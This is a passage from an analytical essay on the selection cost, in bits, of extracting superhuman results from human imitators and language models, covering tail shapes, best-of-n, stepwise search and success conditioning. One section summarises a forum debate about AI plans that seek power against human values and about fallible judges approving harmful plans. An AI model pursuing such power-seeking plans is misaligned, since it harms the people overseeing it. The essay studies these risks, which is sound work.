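The 75% figure depends heavily on how Joo and colleagues broke ties. The pairwise comparisons left 59% of samples with no clear winner and assigned only 31% to an exponential-type tail. Most of the other samples in the 75% were assigned by a third rule, which prefers the distribution that can take fewer shapes. This preference is defensible, and in simulations with a known answer the full procedure identified the right distribution 91% of the time, compared with 58% without the third rule. But for the agricultural researchers, the comparisons ruled out neither the lognormal nor the power law with a cutoff, and the third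 rule chose the latter because the lognormal is more flexible.

A more recent study, *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026), reaches the opposite conclusion about tails. It examined the victories of 1,148 German fighter aces of the Second World War, the research grants of American biologists and computer scientists, and the medals of American Olympic swimmers and French Olympic fencers. It fitted a lognormal, a power law and a geometric distribution (the whole-number version of the exponential) to the upper part of each distribution. The lognormal fitted adequately and was the best of the three in all five groups. A lognormal is heavy-tailed, although less so than a power law.

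Joo and colleagues favoured a power law with a cutoff. Zhukov and colleagues did not include it among their candidates, so their result doesn't rule it out. They also sometimes had too little data to distinguish the distributions they did include. For the 137 fencers, for example, the geometric distribution also passed the test. The shape of the distribution also changed with circumstances. Pilots who scored their first victory in 1940, when highly trained Germans were fighting less prepared opponents, followed a power law. When research funding became much less selective for a time, the tails moved towards the geometric shape.

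The difference between the lognormal and the exponential matters a good deal when selecting from an imitator, because the curves separate beyond the range anyone has observed. The table below compares a lognormal score with median 1 and σ = 1 to an exponential tail and a power-law tail that match it exactly at probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a thousand.

| Tail | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
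|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10 | 22 | 57 | 92 |
| Lognormal | 10 | 22 | 116 | 403 |
| Power law | 10 | 22 | 217 | 2,150 |

These three would be very hard to tell apart in a sample of a few thousand people, because only a few people in it would be beyond the one-in-a-thousand level. But at one in a billion, the highest prediction is 23 times the lowest.

### A limit on human speed

Some human results have a ceiling, and the 100-metre sprint is the best-studied case. *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (Einmahl and Magnus, 2006) estimates the best possible performance in 28 events, given the knowledge, equipment and drug rules of the time. It applies extreme value theory to the best performances of many athletes to estimate where the tail ends, rather than extrapolating from past world records. Its estimate for the men's 100 metres is 9.29 seconds, according to a Tilburg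 University news release.

Later estimates of the men's limit are closer to the actual record. *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory* (Einmahl and Smeets) used personal bests up to June 2008 and found a limit of 9.51 seconds. *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records* (Einmahl and He, 2025) puts it at 9.56 seconds, with a 95% lower confidence bound of 9.49, against Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. For women it estimates 10.34 seconds, against a record of 10.49. The original estimate of 9.29 seconds used one personal best from each of 970 men, while the latest used 25,244 annual bests from 5,618 men. The original estimate is well below the newer confidence bound, so an extrapolated limit can depend heavily on the data and method.

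The men's data give a shape parameter ξ of about −0.20, so the gap between the threshold and the limit shrinks in proportion to p^0.2. Halving the gap requires a p 32 times smaller, or five more bits of selection. Under this estimate, a nine-second 100 metres is beyond the limit, so no amount of selection from a faithful imitator of human sprinters would produce one.

### One ranking, several tails

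Einmahl and He converted running times from seconds into kilometres per hour before the analysis and converted the answer back afterwards. This works because the fastest time is also the highest speed, so every runner keeps the same rank. Such a conversion can still change the tail of the distribution, as chess ratings show.

In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half. Expressed as odds, this is 10^(d/400) to 1. If ratings were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 300 points, a one-in-a-million player would be about 1,430 points above average and a one-in-a-billion player about 1,800.

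The second player's lead is 26% larger on the rating scale. In odds against an average player, it grows more than eightfold, from about 3,700 to 1 to about 31,500 to 1. The expected score barely rises, from 99.973% to 99.997%. The rating is light-tailed, the odds are lognormal and therefore heavy-tailed, and the expected score cannot exceed 100%.

All three scales rank the players identically, so getting past a given player takes the same number of bits on each scale, provided that the base distribution stays the same. It takes 19.9 bits for the first player and 29.9 bits for the second. Whether stronger chess is "exponentially rare" does depend on the scale, as it did for running speeds and their logarithms.

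The award and publication counts in the job-performance dispute have the same problem. A researcher with twenty papers has published twice as many as one with ten, but nobody knows whether that makes them twice as good a scientist, so a heavy tail in paper counts doesn't show that scientific ability has one too.

### Choosing the person and choosing the attempt

Joo and colleagues point out that their data describe differences between people and not changes within one person over time. An imitator can draw on either kind of variation, and which it has depends on whom it imitates. If an imitator first picks a person at random and then behaves as that person would on one occasion, the probability of a particular result is the probability of the person times the probability that this person produces the result. The selection costs add up:

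L = log(1/P(person)) + log(1/P(attempt given person)).

The results of an imitator of one known person vary only as much as that person's own results do. Suppose that writers' average marks have a standard deviation of 10 and that each writer's essays vary around the writer's own average with a standard deviation of 5, both normally distributed. Selecting the best one in a million essays (about 20 bits of selection) from an imitator of all writers gives a mark about 53 above the overall average. The same selection from an imitator of one average writer gives a mark about 24 above it.

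Sprinters show how large the first term can be. Einmahl and He allow each athlete a separate distribution of times and estimate how much those distributions differ among the fastest results. They estimate that a man with one annual best among the top 1,000 has a 63% chance that another of his annual bests is there too. For women the estimate is 64%. If all athletes were alike, the chance would be about 4%. A program that draws at random from the whole list needs 4.7 bits of selection to get a result in that group. Once it has drawn a man who is in the group, it needs 0.7 bits to get another such result from him, so most of the selection goes into finding him.

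A very accurate imitator of one person can therefore leave little to select from. Suppose a chess master would play a certain move in a given position 99.9% of the time. A perfect imitator of her gives that move the same probability, so a program that picks the best of 100 samples would draw 100 copies of it in nine batches out of ten. The program could still reject the common move and accept only the remaining 0.1%, which takes 10 bits of selection, but that remainder includes her mistakes as well as her inspirations. With an imperfect imitator, it also includes the imitator's errors, which are likely to be larger in relative terms where the true probabilities are so small.

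The imitator could produce more variety by varying a person's circumstances instead of the person. It could predict what she would do if she had seen the options in a different order, if the room were slightly colder, or if a random word had just crossed her mind. Many of the options a person doesn't take are ones she never thought of, and this method would reach some of them. However, behaviour predicted for the changed circumstances may not suit the real ones. For example, she might put on a jacket in the colder room that she doesn't need in the real one.

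Language models that continue text from many authors are in a better position than the chess master's imitator, because the start of a text leaves open who is writing it, though this uncertainty shrinks as the text goes on. The many possible wordings of an essay help only if they earn different marks.

### The best of everyone who ever lived

There is a simple ceiling on the first term. The Population Reference Bureau, an American demographic organisation, estimates that about 117 billion people have ever been born. Take an imitator that picks one of them at random and behaves as that person would. Whatever the task, the person who was best at it has a probability of one in 117 billion, so conditioning on that person costs

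log₂(117 × 10⁹) ≈ 36.8 bits, or 25.5 nats.

Selecting any one person from everyone who has ever lived takes at most about 37 bits. This limit is loose for most purposes, because nearly all of those people never attempted a proof or a line of code. If the imitator starts from ten million researchers instead, selecting the best one takes about 23 bits. If several people are about equally good, the number of bits needed to get one of them falls by the base-2 logarithm of their number.

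The 37 bits are enough to select the best person on an ordinary day. Selecting that person's best result from 10,000 attempts takes up to 13 more, so the best single attempt in the history of a very common activity could take about 50. That is still far fewer than the 77 bits needed for a result ten standard deviations above the mean of a normal distribution. People would not have produced a result that rare even if each of the 117 billion had tried ten billion times.

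No human results exist beyond the best person's, so the probabilities an imitator assigns there come from the shape its training has led it to fit and can't be checked against human records. The three diverging tails in the table above show how widely such probabilities can differ. A real imitator runs out of evidence well before 37 bits, since most people left no written trace. If its training text came from 100 million authors, it would run out at about 27 bits.

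### Ten thousand attempts at the same problem

Researchers can sample a language model thousands of times and count how often it succeeds, but they can't sample 117 billion people. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models attempt each problem up to 10,000 times and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. A larger model fixed 15.9% of a set of real software bugs with one attempt and 56% with 250.

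These models have since been overtaken, but the way the curves rise is still informative. The share of problems left unsolved falls roughly as a power of the number of attempts k. That looks strange at first, since for any single problem with success probability p the chance of failing k times in a row is (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain it by the mixture of problems. Suppose that the density of problems with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is small. The share still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1−p)^k, or about

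∫ e^(−pk) · p^(b−1) dp, which is proportional to k^(−b).

The model solves the easy problems in the first few attempts. The remaining problems are ones it almost never solves, so their share shrinks slowly. If b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of problems left unsolved.

Under the same assumption, the share of problems that need more than L nats of selection to solve is proportional to e^(−bL), so difficulty measured in nats has an exponential tail. Schaeffer and colleagues also found cases where the power law fails because the distribution of p has no such tail. They use the estimated distribution of p to forecast the curve from far fewer samples than a direct fit requires.

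These experiments differ from measurements of the tails of human performance in three ways. They score each attempt as right or wrong, so they show how rare success is on different problems, not how good the best answer to one problem gets. People had already solved the problems, so a model that solves more of them is catching up with human results. Finally, the researchers already had the answers or a set of tests, which made the selection nearly perfect.

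### What one record cost

FunSearch, a program that found something no person had found, gives a better idea of what it takes to get a strongly superhuman result. *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes how FunSearch used a language model to search for large *cap sets*. A cap set is a collection of points in a grid, with three possible values for each coordinate, in which no three points lie on a line. In eight dimensions, the largest cap set known before had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

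The language model wrote a short function that ranks points by priority, and a fixed program then added points in that order, skipping any that would put three in line. The score was the size of the resulting set. A run took on the order of a million samples from the model, so the best of one run is a one-in-a-million result, or 20 bits. Four of 140 runs on the eight-dimensional problem reached 512 points. Counting the failed runs, there was one success in roughly 35 million samples, or 25 bits.

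This is at least 12 bits less than for the best person who ever lived, but it doesn't measure how rare the result is under the model's ordinary behaviour, because the prompts changed during the search. FunSearch kept the better functions, put some of them into later prompts and asked the model for an improved version, so late samples built on functions that had already been selected. If a final function descended from ten ancestors, each the best of a hundred candidates, the selections would add up to 66 bits after about a thousand samples. Sampling only from the original prompt might have taken far more than 35 million attempts to reach 512, but no one has measured how many.

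A guarantee that limits how often the model does something bad in answer to the first prompt does not carry over to prompts that contain its own selected outputs. Those prompts would need a separate guarantee.

### Sampling more or training more

Most of the recent superhuman scores of AI systems come from further training and search, rather than from drawing many human-like samples and keeping the best. AlphaGo began with a network that predicted the moves of human players, then improved by playing against itself, and it chose Move 37 by searching ahead. The language models that have led on mathematics and programming since late 2024 have likewise had long reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, often combined with many parallel attempts.

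Researchers dispute whether such training does more than selection could. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave base models and their reinforcement-learned versions the same problems and the same number of attempts. The trained versions were clearly ahead with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and often overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. This suggests that training made the models reliable at things the base models could already do occasionally, and that they lost a few of the rarer solutions.

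A base model may hit the right answer by luck. Some of the problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some of the rarest correct answers and found a sound solution to most of those problems. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had another model check the reasoning and counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. By that count, the trained model they tested on AIME problems did better than its base model however many attempts they allowed.

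Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, raised a different objection, that earlier experiments had stopped training too soon. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks and reported that it found solutions the base model did not produce even with extensive sampling. By contrast, Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got a base model to match its reinforcement-learned version on some benchmarks without further training. Their method repeatedly rewrites parts of an answer and favours versions to which the base model gives a high probability.

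Neither side can show that a solution was absent from the base model. A model that assigns some probability to every text can in principle produce any solution, and a thousand failed attempts show only that the solution's probability is probably below about one in a thousand (ten bits). The disagreement is about how many bits reinforcement learning adds to that probability, where each bit doubles it. It adds a few bits on problems that the base model solves once in a hundred attempts, and perhaps many on the tasks that Liu, Diao and colleagues describe.

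We can learn little about that number from the scores of trained models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model raised its average success rate on AIME problems from 15.6% to 71.0%. By the formula for pass rates, this change requires a divergence of at least 0.77 nats per problem, or 1.1 bits. The real divergence is probably far larger, because the trained model also writes much longer answers in a different style.

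## How does the rarity grow with the length of the task?

The minimum of 1.1 bits for DeepSeek's trained model applies to a single AIME problem. An AIME paper has 15 problems, so a model that solves all of them at the trained model's rate must diverge from its base by at least 15 times as much, or about 17 bits. The costs add up because the problems are independent. When the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its steps, under P and under Q alike, log(Q/P) is a sum with one term per step. For a task of m steps,

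KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q₁‖P₁) + KL(Q₂‖P₂) + … + KL(Qₘ‖Pₘ).

A filter that every step must pass follows the same rule. If a share p of ordinary steps pass, all m steps pass with probability p^m, so selecting for this takes m·log₂(1/p) bits. Requiring each of 100 steps to be better than the median takes 100 bits. Most tasks are less strict, because only the total counts and a good step can make up for a bad one.

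### Raising the average step

Suppose that the m steps have independent, normally distributed scores with average μ and standard deviation σ, and that the task's score is their sum. The sum has an average of mμ and a standard deviation of σ√m. Raising every step's average by δ raises the total by mδ. The ceiling of √(2K) standard deviations, where K is a method's divergence from P, then gives mδ ≤ σ√m·√(2K), or

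K ≥ mδ²/(2σ²).

Exponential tilting raises the mean of each step's bell curve by δ with the smallest possible divergence, δ²/(2σ²) nats. Over m steps, a filter on the total cannot reach the same average gain with less divergence. If it keeps only attempts that beat the average total by at least mδ, its average gain is at least mδ, so its divergence L is at least mδ²/(2σ²). Since L is the negative log of the chance that an ordinary attempt passes, that chance is at most e^(−mδ²/(2σ²)), which falls exponentially with the number of steps.

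The table shows how rare it is to do half a standard deviation better per step on average. That improvement is modest, since an ordinary step is at least that good 31% of the time.

| Steps | Gain in standard deviations of the total | mδ²/(2σ²) in bits | Actual cost of a filter in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 5 | 18 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 15.8 | 180 | 186 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 1,803 | 1,810 |

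Requiring all 100 steps to be above the median takes 100 bits of selection. It raises the average step by 0.80σ, because steps above the median are on average 0.80σ better than the mean. Selecting on the total instead gives the same average gain with about 50 bits.

With a fixed budget of L nats, the total gain on a task of m steps is at most σ√(2mL), so the gain per step is at most σ√(2L/m). Picking the best of a million attempts (20 bits, or about 14 nats) can improve a one-step task by up to about 5.3σ. The limit falls to 0.53σ per step for a task of 100 steps, and to 0.053σ for 10,000 steps.

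The best person's advantage per step also shrinks as the task gets longer. If a million people attempt the 10,000-step task and their steps vary independently, the best of them will be only about 0.05σ per step better than average. An imitator needs about 20 bits to match the best of a million people, however long the task is. But a fixed improvement per step becomes exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. Whether strongly superhuman performance is harder to reach on a long task therefore depends on whether it is measured against the human record or by the improvement per step.

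Exponential rarity also requires step scores with light tails. If the scores follow a Pareto distribution, a very high total most likely comes from one enormous step, and the chance that one of m steps exceeds a large value x is about m·x^(−α). If α = 2, the average step scores 2, so doubling the average total of 1,000 steps requires an extra 2,000. The chance that one of the steps provides this is about 1,000/2,000², or one in 4,000, which is about 12 bits. For a million steps, doubling the average total has a rarity of only about 22 bits.

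### What best-of-n does to long outputs

*Large deviations* theory, which studies how quickly such chances shrink, extends the calculation beyond normal scores. The chance that m steps average at least s is roughly e^(−m·J(s)), where J is the *rate function*. For normal steps, J(μ + δ) is δ²/(2σ²). In general, J(s) is the smallest divergence per step that lets a policy average s.

The best of n long attempts should score near the level s that one attempt in n reaches. With rate function J, this is where n·e^(−m·J(s)) = 1. If n = e^(mk), then J(s) = k, so the best attempt scores about as well per step as the best policy with a divergence of k nats per step.

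Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved this for language models in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, under the simplifying assumptions that each token is an independent draw from the same distribution and that the reward is a bounded sum over tokens. Under a limit on KL divergence, the best policy tilts every token in the same way. Its improvement is reliable on long outputs, because the probability that its average reward per token strays from the expected value falls exponentially with length. They also proved that any policy within the same limit whose average reward is within ε of the best policy's has a KL divergence from it of at most ε times the strength of the tilt.

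Yang and colleagues give an example with three tokens that have ordinary probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%, where the first token has the highest reward. If a policy can diverge from these probabilities by at most 0.11 nats per token, the best policy raises the first token's probability to 39%. For a sequence of ten tokens the limit is 1.1 nats, and since e^1.1 is about 3, the matching method picks the best of three sequences. They describe the average mix of tokens in that sequence as "remarkably close" to the best policy's. But the formula for best-of-n shows that this method's divergence is at most ln 3 − 2/3, or 0.43 nats, and no method with that divergence could achieve more than about 62% of the best policy's gain in reward.

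The gap closes with length because best-of-n falls short of ln n by only about one nat, however large n is. That is most of a 1.1-nat budget but less than 1% of the 110 nats that the same limit allows for a thousand tokens.

A run of ten copies of the first token is about 780 times as likely under the best policy as under ordinary sampling, while best-of-3 cannot make any sequence more than three times as likely. The ratio between these factors grows exponentially with sequence length. The safety advantage of a capped rule such as best-of-3 over tilting can therefore grow with length, even when both have nearly the same average reward.

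Real tokens depend on the ones before them. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of previous tokens, with a reward that adds up over neighbouring contexts. The total divergence is again m times an amount per step, plus a term for the starting point. The best policy favours a token both for its own reward and for the rewards likely to follow it. With n = e^(mk), the divergence between best-of-n and the best policy, divided by m, goes to zero as m grows.

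Even under that limit, two policies could be 100 nats apart over a million tokens, or 0.0001 nats per token, and an observer could easily tell them apart from one whole text. Balasundaram and Rameshwar also examine a task with a single step and continuous rewards. In that case, the two policies coincide exactly only if the reward has a maximum and rewards become exponentially rarer further below it.

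The proof also assumes that the model can eventually get from any context to any other. This excludes anything that stays fixed from start to end, such as the writer's identity.

### Skill pays off at every step

A good chess player tends to make many good moves in a game, because her skill affects all of them. The steps of a human performance are therefore not independent, and selecting for a shared cause such as skill has to happen only once.

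In the earlier example, the writers' average marks have a standard deviation of 10, and each writer's essays have a standard deviation of 5 around that writer's average. Suppose the task is now a series of essays by one person, and we want a series whose average mark is 20 above the overall average. The table shows how much selection is needed to get such a series from an imitator of one average writer and from an imitator that first picks a writer at random.

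| Essays in the series | Imitator of one average writer | Imitator of all writers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 bits | 4.8 bits |
| 10 | 120 bits | 5.4 bits |
| 100 | 1,161 bits | 5.5 bits |

An average writer has to be lucky in every essay, so a series of essays that all reach the required quality becomes rarer as the series gets longer. For an imitator of all writers, the rarity approaches 5.5 bits, which is the rarity of a writer two standard deviations better than average, because such a writer routinely produces essays of that quality.

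A language model can use the same shortcut within a single text. If the first page is unusually good, a model that imitates people faithfully predicts that the author is unusually able, so its ordinary continuation is better too. Most of the divergence then comes from the early steps.

The shortcut works only up to the level of the best demonstrator. Among a million writers, the best averages about 47.5 marks above the overall average. A series of 100 essays that averages 50 marks above it requires that writer (20 bits) and 2.5 extra marks per essay, which is half the standard deviation of her essays. By the first table, those extra marks add 22 bits over 100 essays and 186 bits over 1,000. The total is 42 bits for 100 essays and 206 for 1,000, and from there it grows in proportion to length.

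Long tasks often need several skills, and people who have all of them are rarer than people who have one. If a project needs one-in-a-thousand ability in each of five unrelated skills, only one person in 10¹⁵ qualifies, and selecting that person takes 50 bits. Singling out any person who has ever been born takes at most 37 bits, so probably nobody has had that combination. An imitator could do better by switching between experts as a team does, if its demonstrations include such teams.

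The same is true of any other cause that has to be chosen only once. For instance, a player who decides to consult a chess engine benefits at every later move, but the improbability of that decision doesn't grow with the length of the game.

### Games move by move

A human player would choose AlphaGo's Move 37 about 1 time in 10,000, so getting it from an imitator of human players takes 13 bits of selection. That is for one exact move in one position. If a player made 99 other moves in the game, and a professional would have played each of them half the time, reproducing those moves would take another 99 bits, far more than Move 37 itself.

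Suppose a strong chess player picks the engine's first choice 55% of the time. If the moves are independent, the chance of matching the engine on 40 moves in a row is 0.55⁴⁰, or about one in 24 billion, which is 35 bits. Over 80 moves it would be 69 bits.

The figure of 35 bits overstates how rare it is to play as well as the engine, because many positions have several equally good moves. If half the positions have two best moves, and the player picks one of the two 80% of the time, the figure falls to 24 bits. Allowing a few misses lowers it even more, to 19 bits for matching at least 36 of the 40 moves.

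The average of 55% also leaves out variation between positions, which raises the number of bits, and between players, which lowers it. If the player finds the engine's move 95% of the time in easy positions and 15% of the time in hard ones, and half the positions are hard, matching all 40 moves takes 56 bits. If one player in a thousand matches the engine 75% of the time, picking that player takes 10 bits and matching 40 moves in a row takes 17 more, or 27 in total.

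Such calculations require data on how often players choose any of the acceptable moves in each position, and an average match rate is a poor substitute.

### Selecting at every step

So far the filter has scored only finished attempts, and the number of attempts needed has grown exponentially with the result's rarity in bits. A program can avoid this growth if it can judge each step as it goes. For example, if it draws ten candidates for each of 40 steps and keeps the highest-scoring one before moving on, it draws 400 steps in total, the same number as in ten complete attempts.

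If the scores at each of the 40 steps are normal and independent with standard deviation σ, the best of ten candidates for a step scores on average 1.54σ above the mean. Picking the best of ten at every step therefore gains about 62σ in total. Picking the best of ten complete attempts gains only about 9.7σ, because the standard deviation of the total score is √40 σ.

| Method | Steps drawn | Total gain | KL divergence | Largest factor on any output |
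|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 complete attempts | 400 | 9.7σ | 2 bits | 10 |
| Best of 10 at each of 40 steps | 400 | 62σ | 81 bits | 10⁴⁰ |
| Filter on complete attempts that requires 62σ | about 4 × 10²³ | 62σ | 73 bits | about 10²² |

Stepwise selection can make an outcome up to 10⁴⁰ times as likely, because each of the 40 steps can contribute a factor of up to 10 and these factors multiply. A harm that takes a single step becomes at most ten times as likely at that step, but one that depends on a particular choice at every step could increase by the full factor.

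The number of draws is therefore a poor measure of how far a program has moved from human-like behaviour. The methods in the first two rows use the same amount of computing, but one has 40 times the divergence of the other. For a filter on finished attempts, using little computing does imply a small divergence, so low computing use is a convenient safeguard. Stepwise selection removes that safeguard, as in FunSearch, which put selected programs into later prompts.

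Stepwise selection needs a useful score for unfinished work. Chess programs have one because they can estimate who is winning in any position. A proof checker can confirm that a line follows from the previous ones, but not that it leads towards the theorem. The steps may also depend on each other, so choosing the one that looks best now can leave only poor options later. The best policy in Balasundaram and Rameshwar's model takes later rewards into account, unlike a program that keeps the candidate with the highest immediate reward.

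### Thirty-three bits or a hundred thousand

The difference between judging whole attempts and judging steps also explains a disagreement on the online forum LessWrong. The post *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation in which its author, Raemon, and the researcher John Wentworth imagine asking an AI for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth argues that most plans that would work involve gaining power in ways hostile to human values, so the hard part is finding a good plan among a huge number of bad ones.

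Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, asked in a reply collected in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies* why it mattered whether 1% or 0.00000001% of the plans were good, since the difference was only between 7 bits and 33. He argued that anyone who could tell good plans from bad ones could train a model to copy their judgements, then use reinforcement learning to find plans that the model rated highly. He thought the techniques of the time could easily supply 33 bits, though the number needed might be much larger. He would be surprised if people could reach 50 bits and then met a fundamental obstacle.

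Oliver Habryka, who posts as habryka, objected that judging a plan might take ten hours. He estimated that the 10⁸ evaluations needed to find even one good plan to learn from would then take about 100,000 years. His figure is too low for the case Steinhardt had described. A share of 0.00000001% is one in 10¹⁰, so the search would take about 11 million years.

jsteinhardt answered that this would be true only if every failed plan looked equally bad. In practice people can say which of two plans is better, and they can point to the part of a plan that is wrong. He cited an experiment in which a system learned to do a backflip. Learning would have been hopeless if the only feedback had been whether the backflip succeeded, but it became feasible when people compared attempts and picked the one that was more like a backflip.

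Habryka doubted that rankings would yield 33 bits in a reasonable time if each evaluation took ten hours. He also argued that recognising success is often much easier than achieving it. For example, people can easily tell whether a self-driving car has had an accident, but building one that never has any is hard. Steinhardt claimed, more narrowly, that for most problems of the kind that come up in machine learning, people who can recognise good answers can also find them, given enough engineering.

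Steinhardt also gave the much larger figure. When Habryka said that a good plan was unlikely to be within 33 bits, Steinhardt agreed that 33 was far too optimistic and gave a 50% confidence interval of 1,000 to 100,000 bits. He gave no calculation. Both thought the number was probably large, but they disagreed about whether training could supply that many bits.

The 33 bits came from a percentage chosen to make a point, and the larger range is one researcher's guess. Both describe how rare good plans are among an AI's proposals, where "good" includes being harmless. This differs from how rare superhuman results are among human-like outputs, and a plan could be rare in one sense but common in the other.

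Long tasks can easily reach the larger range. With a shift of half a standard deviation per step, 1,000 bits corresponds to about 5,500 independent steps and 100,000 bits to about 550,000. Sampling whole plans could not reach even 1,000 bits, because it would take about 10³⁰¹ attempts. But picking the best of ten candidates at each of 301 steps can make a particular plan up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely with about 3,000 evaluations. At ten hours each, those evaluations would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of one person's working time. Steinhardt's optimism is therefore reasonable if people can judge a plan in parts, but Habryka's objection is strong if they can judge it only as a whole.

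A complicated plan may also have a much simpler counterpart. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* points out that, instead of specifying every step, one could plan to build a powerful system and delegate the problem to it, and that this plan need not take more bits to describe when the problem takes longer.

Another commenter, JBlack, argued that the judge's mistakes also limit the search. Suppose the judge wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. If there are 10¹⁰ harmful plans for every good one, 10,000 harmful plans will pass for each good one, and if there are 10⁵⁰, 10⁴⁴ will pass. Steinhardt replied that people can check a plan twice and combine several sources of information. Two independent checks with that error rate would wrongly approve one harmful plan in 10¹², but JBlack doubted that the checks would be independent. If both judges overlook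 the same kind of harm, the second check will catch few of the harmful plans that the first one missed.

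## How much of the selected gain is skill and not luck or scoring error?

JBlack's point that judges are fallible applies to every filter. An output can score highly because it is good, because something outside the imitator's control went well, or because the scorer made a mistake. All three use up selection in the same way, but only the first is a real and repeatable improvement.

If a million people each guess the results of twenty coin tosses, about one of them will get all twenty right. Conditioning an imitator of these people on a perfect score takes 20 bits of selection and reproduces the winner's guesses. On the next twenty tosses, those guesses will be right ten times on average, so the selection did not improve the guessing at all.

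### Copying a lucky run

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses the practice of collecting many runs, keeping the successful ones and training a model to imitate them. Developers often improve language models this way, by training them on their own correct answers.

His simplest example is a choice between two slot machines, known in the field as a two-armed bandit. Arm 1 pays out 49.5% of the time and arm 2 pays out 50.5% of the time. The original policy (the rule that sets the probability of each action) picks each arm half the time, so it succeeds 50% of the time. Among its successful runs, 49.5% used arm 1 and 50.5% used arm 2. A model that imitates those runs picks the arms in these proportions, and its success rate is

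0.495 × 0.495 + 0.505 × 0.505 = 0.50005.

Always picking arm 2 would give 0.505, so imitating success closes only 1% of the gap.

We can see where the selection cost went by splitting it into two parts. If p is the overall chance of success, then

ln(1/p) = KL(actions in successful runs ‖ ordinary actions) + the average of ln(1/P(success given the action)) over successful runs.

The first term measures how much the choice of action changed, and the second measures how lucky the successful runs were, given the actions they took. In the bandit, the total is 0.693 nats (one bit) and the first term is only 0.00005 nats, so nearly all of the total comes from luck.

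Luck can account for most of the selection, measured in bits, even when the choice of approach matters a lot. If one approach to a problem works 1% of the time, another works 0.01% of the time, and people try them equally often, conditioning on success amounts to 7.6 bits. The imitator then picks the better approach 99% of the time, but this change accounts for only 0.9 of those bits, and the imitator still succeeds just under 1% of the time.

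Russo proves that three quantities are equal in every situation where a policy has to act. The first is the relative improvement from switching once to the imitated actions, which is the gain in the chance of success divided by the original chance. The second is the size of the change in policy, measured by the χ² divergence, which is the average squared relative change in the actions' probabilities. The third is what he calls *action-influence*, which is the variance of the chance of success across actions divided by the square of its average.

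For a single choice, the proof starts from Bayes' rule. Let π₀(a) be the original probability of action a, Q(a) its chance of success and V̄ the average of Q(a) under π₀. The imitating policy then gives action a the probability π₀(a)·Q(a)/V̄. The relative change in that probability is Q(a)/V̄ − 1, and its average square under π₀ is Var(Q)/V̄². The new success rate is the average of Q²/V̄ under π₀, which exceeds V̄ by Var(Q)/V̄, so the relative gain in success is also Var(Q)/V̄². In the bandit, the average squared change, the relative gain and Var(Q)/V̄² are all 0.0001.

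Imitating success exactly therefore never lowers the success rate. When the method fails, the policy hardly changes, and a developer can detect this by comparing the old and new policies without running either again. Repeating the procedure helps, but slowly. Each round multiplies the odds of picking arm 2 by 1.02, so reaching a 99% chance of picking it would take about 230 rounds.

This kind of luck does not matter for some tasks, such as when a language model writes a text, because the only chance involved is in the model's choice of words, and those words can be copied exactly. A proof that a model found on one attempt in a million is still valid. Russo notes that in such deterministic settings, a model that imitates the successful runs reaches the same situations as often as those runs did. Imitation does not reproduce the luck when the result also depends on chance events in the world,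 as it does for an investment, a medical treatment or a game against an unpredictable opponent.

### When the bar is too high

Russo's guarantee requires "success" to mean the thing we care about. Other definitions had already caused problems in Decision Transformer and similar methods, which train a model on recorded runs to predict the next action given a desired result. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes a gambling game in which one action always returns 1 and another loses 2.5 on average but returns 1 half the time. If the recorded player chose them equally often, a third of the runs that returned 1 were gambles. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, no matter how much data it is trained on.

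Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way can reliably reach a goal only if knowing that a run reached it gives no information about the chance events along the way. To fix this, they group runs by what the player did and label each run with its group's average return. On a scale where the best possible result is 1, their method scored 1.00 on a gambling task, 0.99 on a version of Connect Four and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. Conditioning on the raw return scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57.

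Success is often defined as a return above a threshold, which is also how a best-result filter works. Russo tests this on 100 options. One reliably returns about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often return close to 0 or 1. A threshold of 0.85 works well, because the reliable option passes it 80% of the time and a typical volatile one about 25% of the time. The reliable option's share of the choices rises from 1% to about 3%. At a threshold of 0.99, the reliable option passes only 1.5% of the time and a volatile one roughly 6%, so the reliable option's share falls to about 0.2%. The stricter filter selects for volatility and lowers the average return.

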